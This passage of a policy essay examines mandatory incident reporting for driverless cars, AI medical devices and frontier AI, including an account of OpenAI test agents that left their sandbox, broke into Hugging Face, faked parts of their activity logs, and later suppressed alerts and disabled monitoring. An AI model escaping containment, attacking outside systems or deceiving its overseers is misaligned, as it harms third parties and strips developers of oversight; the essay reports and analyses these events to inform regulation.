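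The evidence for sharing with outsiders is weaker. Anthropic passed the misuse categories from its pilot to its safeguards team, but it hasn't reported any resulting fixes. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days after users complained and posted their conversations online. Those posts were a kind of data sharing, though no researcher or regulator had to arrange it.

Public datasets have had at least one clear use in safety. In 2024, Liwei Jiang and colleagues, several of them at the Allen Institute, searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for ways people get around chatbots' safeguards. They found about 5,700 groups of tactics and used them to create 262,000 training examples that teach models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar. The institute later used some of these examples to train its Tülu 3 models. Models trained on the examples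 resisted more attacks in tests, but nobody has measured whether the training prevented harm to real users.

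## Has mandatory reporting made driverless cars and medical AI safer?

Driverless cars and AI medical devices have the longest record of mandatory reporting of any deployed AI systems. Companies in the United States have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Medical device manufacturers have had to report deaths and serious injuries since the 1980s, so the requirement has applied to AI devices from the start.

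### Which crashes must companies report?

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order binds only the companies it names, currently 106, and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least on some roads, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. A "Level 2" driver assistance system steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road. A company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

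NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), now in force, requires companies to report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies with these systems must also send monthly reports of crashes that did more than $1,000 of damage, and of less damaging crashes if their car ran into something or was the only vehicle involved.

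The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed what happened. A late, incomplete or false report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep secret the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash, which is often what an outsider would most want to read.

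The 2025 amendment relaxed the rules and introduced the $1,000 threshold. Companies no longer have to report the worst crashes within one day, file a report in months when nothing happened, or repeat what another company has already reported. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. Little useful information seems to have been lost, since the agency had read thousands of reports and found that those about minor scrapes rarely helped.

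The requests NHTSA rejected in the same notice may matter more. It declined to make companies report near misses and miles driven, or to have someone verify the reports. NHTSA regards the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and thinks verification would delay the warning.

### From a crash report to a software fix

Between December 2022 and April 2024, Waymo's cars hit chains or gates seven times, without injuring anyone. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 reports of these and other incidents, 17 of which involved collisions, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). NHTSA learned of the collisions from Waymo's mandatory reports. It had to learn in other ways about incidents without a collision, such as cars driving in lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

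Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records that Waymo told NHTSA about nine more collisions with similar barriers after the agency asked for information. In November 2024 Waymo released software that made such collisions much less likely, and every car had it by 26 December. The company filed a recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, more than four months after it had updated the last one. The recall formally recorded a defect that Waymo had already addressed, and no car went back to a garage. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025.

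Waymo says it had found the problem itself and was working on a fix when the investigation began. If so, the reports may have put pressure on the company, but its engineers learned nothing new from them.

Much the same happened at Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. Cruise had reported three crashes in which its car braked hard and someone hit it from behind, and NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), the company gave the agency data showing that its cars were less likely than human drivers to brake unexpectedly, and that software updates had reduced the problem further. In July 2024 NHTSA asked for a recall based on updates Cruise had already made. The company filed it in August, 20 months after the investigation began.

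A single mandatory report can prompt NHTSA to open an investigation. In January 2026 it opened one after a report that a Waymo car had hit and injured a child near a school (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)).

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

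The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that was supposed to cover events before, during and after the crash, but it left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video, which Cruise had meanwhile provided at the agency's request.

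California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence to run driverless cars, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide, according to ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024). In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to install software that would have kept the car still after the crash. It agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million fine in September 2024 and a $500,000 criminal fine two months later for filing a false report. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charge for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement. California's utilities regulator fined the company another $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors' Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*.

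Cruise's fines of about $2.1 million were small for a company that General Motors had funded with billions. Losing its licence was much worse. By January 2025, when NHTSA closed its investigation into how the cars behaved around pedestrians, Cruise had ceased business operations (NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025)).

More testing before release would probably not have revealed the fault that led Cruise to recall 950 driverless cars. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a company would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such collision.

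### Dangerous driving without a crash

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. It hit nobody, so Waymo did not have to report the incident under NHTSA's reporting order, and the agency learned of it from the media. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concludes that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

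The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, including five after Waymo had written to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another case in Austin a month later. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus, and a remote worker in Michigan was prompted to say whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Updating the driving software could not have prevented the worker's mistake, which is a reason to monitor the whole deployed system.

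Waymo also had trouble on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. A viral video had also shown one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. The department called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

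On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they made mistakes when someone directed traffic by hand (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The California restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

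A duty to report near misses might have revealed some of this sooner, but it would produce far more reports. When NHTSA investigated Cruise, the company found 1,113 records of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which had ended in a collision. To use so many records, an agency would need clear definitions and probably software to sort them.

### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. That is a reduction of 841 crashes, from about 1,025 to roughly 185.

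Waymo's cars were in 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have been, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. Chance could easily have made a count this small lower than the long-run average, but even if that average were nine, the reduction would be about 85%.

Waymo has described its human benchmark as one for surface streets, so the results are probably weak evidence about safety on freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures count only crashes, so they don't include cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

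An outside study broadly supports Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, used crashes reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was much less data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher.

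Comparing the raw number of reported driverless-car crashes with police statistics would have made the cars look several times more dangerous than they were. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while until 2025 a robotaxi company had to report a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park. After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes on public roads, the researchers had 736 crashes with the automation on. They judged that only 22% of these were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have told the police.

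The remaining crashes included 89 with Waymo's cars, 50 with Cruise's and 10 with Zoox's. These counts don't show which company was safest, because the order doesn't require companies to report mileage and only Waymo had volunteered it. Waymo's cars had 64 of their crashes while driverless, over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. Outsiders can't calculate this rate for the other companies. NHTSA made Cruise report its mileage, but only as part of the settlement over the false reports.

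Crash counts are even less reliable for driver assistance systems. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data may therefore report more crashes. Ranking manufacturers by crash count could penalise those that monitor their cars best.

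### Did the reporting make cars safer?

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show that reporting made its cars safer. The reporting order took effect across the whole country at once, so there are no similar but exempt companies to compare Waymo with, whereas studies of surgeons' published death rates could use states that didn't publish them. Waymo also has other reasons to avoid crashes, including lawsuits, state permits and passengers who could choose another taxi. Comparing crash rates over time wouldn't settle the question either, because the software has improved every year and the 2025 amendment changed which crashes must be reported.

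The investigations are better evidence of the reports' effects. NHTSA opened several investigations because of the reports, including the one into Cruise's braking, and says that reports on driver assistance systems have informed many more. The reports also made the insurers' study possible. But in both cases with a detailed chronology, the company fixed its software before filing the recall, and Waymo started its fixes before NHTSA asked. Reporting probably speeds up some fixes and makes known faults harder to neglect, but nobody knows how many crashes it has prevented.

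Regulators' other powers seem to have mattered at least as much as mandatory reporting. NHTSA could demand the video from Cruise, and California could bar both companies' cars from some or all of its roads. If the rules had only required reports, the public would have had to rely on Cruise's account of the crash.

### How AI medical devices reach the market

By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of AI medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them software for reading scans. About 96% of AI devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This means that it has the same purpose and that any technical differences raise no new kinds of safety question. Clearance usually doesn't require a clinical trial. The makers of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might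 instead test it on stored scans that experts have already labelled.

Clearance is quick and cheap, and it makes sense for a product that differs little from its predecessor. But the FDA may have cleared that predecessor by comparing it with a still older device, and small differences can add up along the chain. In 2023 Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced these chains for AI devices and found that more than a third led back to a device without AI. In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices and found none for 43% of them. The companies may have had unpublished data, but doctors couldn't check it.

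Since clearance settles so little about how a device performs in practice, much depends on what manufacturers and hospitals report afterwards.

### What do adverse-event reports miss?

A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors, as it is for drugs. Like the drug database, the device database doesn't record how often a product is used.

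Boris Babic and colleagues searched this database for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, nearly all about a handful of products. The other devices, more than 800, had almost none, more likely because few people recognised or reported their mistakes than because they worked very well.

The reports that exist are often uninformative. In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108. Another 148 contained too little information to tell. The reporting form was designed for devices like pumps and pacemakers, and has no standard place to record that a model did worse on scans from a new machine or on a different group of patients.

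David Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 safety events reported between 2015 and 2021. Most involved faults in the device, often in the data it collected, such as a poor image. About 7% were problems with how people used the device, and these were roughly four times as likely to harm someone as the device faults. The difference may arise partly because people report use problems only when someone gets hurt.

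Individual mistakes by diagnostic software can be almost impossible to notice. Suppose a doctor uses a program to check 1,000 brain scans a year, 10 of which show bleeding. If the program detects 95% of bleeds, it misses one every two years. If an update lowers this to 90%, it misses one a year. No doctor could spot the change from experience, and the doctor may catch a bleed the program missed and think no more about it. Across a million scans, though, the updated program would miss 500 more bleeds.

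A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how this can happen. Its maker, Epic, had sold it to hundreds of American hospitals, and the FDA had not reviewed it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues compared its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they tested, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. A collection of incident reports could not have shown this, because finding it required checking every patient's outcome, including those for whom the system had raised no alert.

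### Recalls of AI medical devices

In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these, and most of the rest involved devices that worked slowly or stopped working.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for devices cleared through the 510(k) process in general. This may be because clearance lets through faults that a clinical trial would have caught, and devices with no reported clinical validation did have more recalls. But an early recall can also mean the manufacturer was watching closely and acted quickly.

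Companies listed on the stock market made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch early. Listed companies probably also sell more units, so more people can notice a fault. Some of the products are whole scanners or laboratory machines that can fail in other ways, so the number of recalls doesn't show how many faults came from the AI.

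### Crashes, missed diagnoses and bad advice

A crash leaves damage that other people can see, the car's sensors record it, and the company can count the miles driven between crashes. Police and insurance records show how often human drivers crash, for comparison. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion from medical software may not find out for months, if ever, and the manufacturer may never hear about it. Researchers can still measure the software's accuracy by comparing its answers with later diagnoses, and they can test doctors on the same scans, but both require setting up a study.

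Chatbots meet some of these conditions. The developer can record and count conversations, as a robotaxi company counts miles, and it can change the product within hours. But the developer usually doesn't see the harm from a chatbot's advice, which makes that harm more like a missed diagnosis than a crash. No one has established how often people would have come to similar harm without the chatbot. No American agency has a general power to recall a chatbot as NHTSA can recall a car.

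## What did disclosure laws do when AI agents broke out of a test?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models and data. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. California's SB 53, which had taken effect about six months earlier, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but state officials said this one did not qualify.

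### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as large frontier developers and have extra duties.

| Duty | Who must do it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
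| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | The public | Yearly review, with changes published within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers | The public | By the model's release |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
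| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering it |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovering the danger |

The developer's framework covers how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. The law lists these topics but doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. It does require the developer to follow its framework, so promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, though it would have to publish the weaker framework and justify the change.

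A smaller frontier developer's report on a new model has to give little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement, so companies that already published thorough system cards had little to add.

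The law limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people the wrong dose of a medicine or one that flattered users in a crisis.

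The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

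If thieves copied a company's most capable model, the company would have to report the theft under this law only if someone got hurt. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The state's reporting form needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public can file reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed that doesn't name the companies.

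A large developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. For a company with annual revenue of more than $500 million, each fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

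### Trust but verify

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the thinking behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Governments risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that makes it easier to decide when to act. AI companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then check what the companies say.

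The law does much more to establish trust in developers than to check on them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, which proved fairly accurate in 2026.

Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen outside assessment and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, but they still regard SB 53 as a critical first step. Some people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations it concerns, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

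### How the incident became public

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible and published a preliminary account. In later updates, it said that one of the models was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the models had also got into a few accounts on other online services.

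The full account came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI admitted to several mistakes in a summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. When a related security problem came up in early July, the people handling it did not understand the wider danger, and the tests resumed. OpenAI used automated monitors on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

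METR and Redwood had less freedom than an official investigator would have. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warning signs in May. Mission Local also reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

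Under these limits, outsiders could check OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not of what its managers did. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job, but that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. Members of Congress had also asked the company for key records, with little success.

### Why didn't OpenAI have to report it to California?

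At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already examined the definition and reached a similar but more cautious conclusion.

Three of the four types of incident require a kind of actual harm that hadn't happened. Nobody was injured, and the financial damage was limited. The only remaining type was deception by a model, which requires several conditions to be met at once.

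The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena weren't sure that this was deception, since the agents might just have used every means available to complete the task. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because a break-in with limited damage falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion-dollar loss.

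The case for reporting became stronger after Snow spoke. Mission Local reported that METR had found agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models could make loss-of-control incidents possible. A developer could still argue that none of this showed a higher risk of catastrophe as the law defines it.

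Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism is that the definition requires a developer to report an event only if it is already clear that a model deceived the developer or has become more dangerous, but the state needs information about the event to judge whether either is true. They would instead require a short report whenever an event was unexpected, showed advanced ability in an area such as hacking or biology, or revealed a security failure.

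The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, because the federal car safety agency found that reports of minor scrapes rarely helped it, and a state office with few AI specialists could easily receive more reports than it can use. But an attack on another company by agents that nobody had told to do it is clearly more serious than a minor scrape.

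A report under SB 53 would probably have added little in this case anyway. The law requires the date and a short description, and the state would have kept the report confidential. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July contained far more information.

### Rules that start at release

The prototype behind most of the attack was an internal model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they make a model available to others, so OpenAI never had to publish one for this prototype, and regulators could not have learned about it from system cards.

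The agents also ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, because the company wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during this kind of exercise. In that test, giving the model ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A model can therefore be far more dangerous inside the company than in the product customers use, but rules tied to release are based on the opposite assumption.

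SB 53 does place some requirements on internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. OpenAI's summaries may have mentioned problems like the ones in May, but outsiders can't check because the summaries are confidential.

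Arnold and Llerena expect this gap to grow, because developers will often use their most capable models before anyone else can. They suggest regular reports on unreleased models, which would also remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release. They warn that requiring companies to report risk assessment results can backfire if the law sets no minimum for the assessments, because a company could report less by testing less.

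### Why did the EU's law apply?

In July 2025, only China and the EU made developers of general-purpose AI report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission's reporting template specifies that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report incidents.

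A voluntary code of practice tells developers how they can comply with the Act. Its deadline for a first report depends on the kind of incident. A developer has two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to someone's health.

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act, and note that the company informed the AI Office. The European rules suit this case better than California's because they count a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable, while California's definition depends on deaths, injuries, enormous losses or a particular kind of deception.

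The Act, however, exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but according to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the Act applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The Act was probably easier to apply to the July incident because OpenAI had already begun to release one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be harder to apply to an attack by an unreleased prototype alone, and Herbosch and Bastians warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

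The timing also limits what we can learn from this case about the duty's effect. The duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking it until August 2026, a few weeks after the incident. By then OpenAI had already disclosed the incident publicly.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 22 August OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to cover the monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, and to include stronger cybersecurity rules (Goryachev 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

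These changes would address the failure, since OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests that went wrong. They would also place a burden on competitors that OpenAI had already decided to accept. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports the objection that such rules would protect the largest companies from competition. The changes could address the failure and still have that effect, but a rule that applied only to companies training models this capable would do little to exclude small competitors.

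State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have enacted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after OpenAI's leaders and several members of Congress opposed it. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident.

He may well be right that the incident would have been reportable under SB 1047. It is less clear that an audit would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own staff saw the warning signs and didn't recognise how serious they were. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said he didn't regret his opposition and would rather regulate AI at the federal level.

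### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

State attorneys general could demand information without an AI law. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August in an investigation under its consumer protection laws (Gold, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California served its own subpoena on 30 September.

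On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

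The state also complains that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is accurate, even subpoenas produced much less than the state wanted.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company points to the technical and independent reports it published, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying and disclosing cases where agents act against instructions. It also says it has cooperated with the attorney general and will continue to.

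OpenAI has a point about its competitors. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents got into other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those either. But the state's accusation is partly about what OpenAI told the public, and similar failures at other companies don't rebut that part. The court has yet to decide whether any of OpenAI's conduct broke the law. The 53 or so undisclosed incidents may have been much less serious than the ones OpenAI published.

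Bonta is relying on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000, though courts can count violations in ways that give much larger totals. The state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, which would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

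Boone also mentions a later problem that may fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident better than the attack on Hugging Face does. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles the fourth kind of incident in the law, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. To qualify, the incident would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report under SB 53, the law would keep it from public view.

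### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In September, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in a different way. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but the group says the company failed to do so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

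OpenAI had rejected a similar complaint from the group in February about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It said then that it was confident it complied with SB 53, and that the wording of its framework had been ambiguous.

The September allegation shows how the law is supposed to work. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy could expect some criticism. Now a large developer can be fined for this, and anyone can read its framework and look for broken commitments. The Midas Project could make its accusation without confidential information because a missing document is easy to notice. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a published assessment was accurate, or whether the company had followed the parts of its framework that cover internal work.

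The February dispute also shows that a developer, because it writes its own framework, can make its commitments too vague for anyone to prove it broke them. Only the attorney general can sue over an alleged violation, and the fine is at most $1 million. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

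### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Both resemble SB 53, and Arnold and Llerena note that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition, so the attack on Hugging Face would arguably have been exempt in all three states.

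Illinois made the more important change. Its law is the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to a California State Senate press release. This requirement addresses the criticism that nobody systematically checks whether developers follow their frameworks, but its effectiveness depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. An auditor with access only to released models would have missed OpenAI's prototype.

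California took a smaller step in the same direction on 9 September, when Newsom signed SB 813 (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). It creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety risks of AI systems, according to the California State Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion bill signed the same day, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These laws could make it easier to find a competent auditor and harder for a developer to hire one biased in its favour. Like most California laws, they should take effect in January, so they played no part in the July incident.

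No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella list some older rules that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people when certain kinds of their personal data leak. These rules protect investors and the people whose data was exposed, but they don't require a company to say that its agents ignored instructions or escaped from a test.

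Two measures in Congress were still proposals in mid-September. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. A Senate proposal would give developers a duty of care and let the Commerce Secretary ask for evidence that they were taking precautions. The government's early-access scheme for frontier models is voluntary and designed for models being prepared for release.

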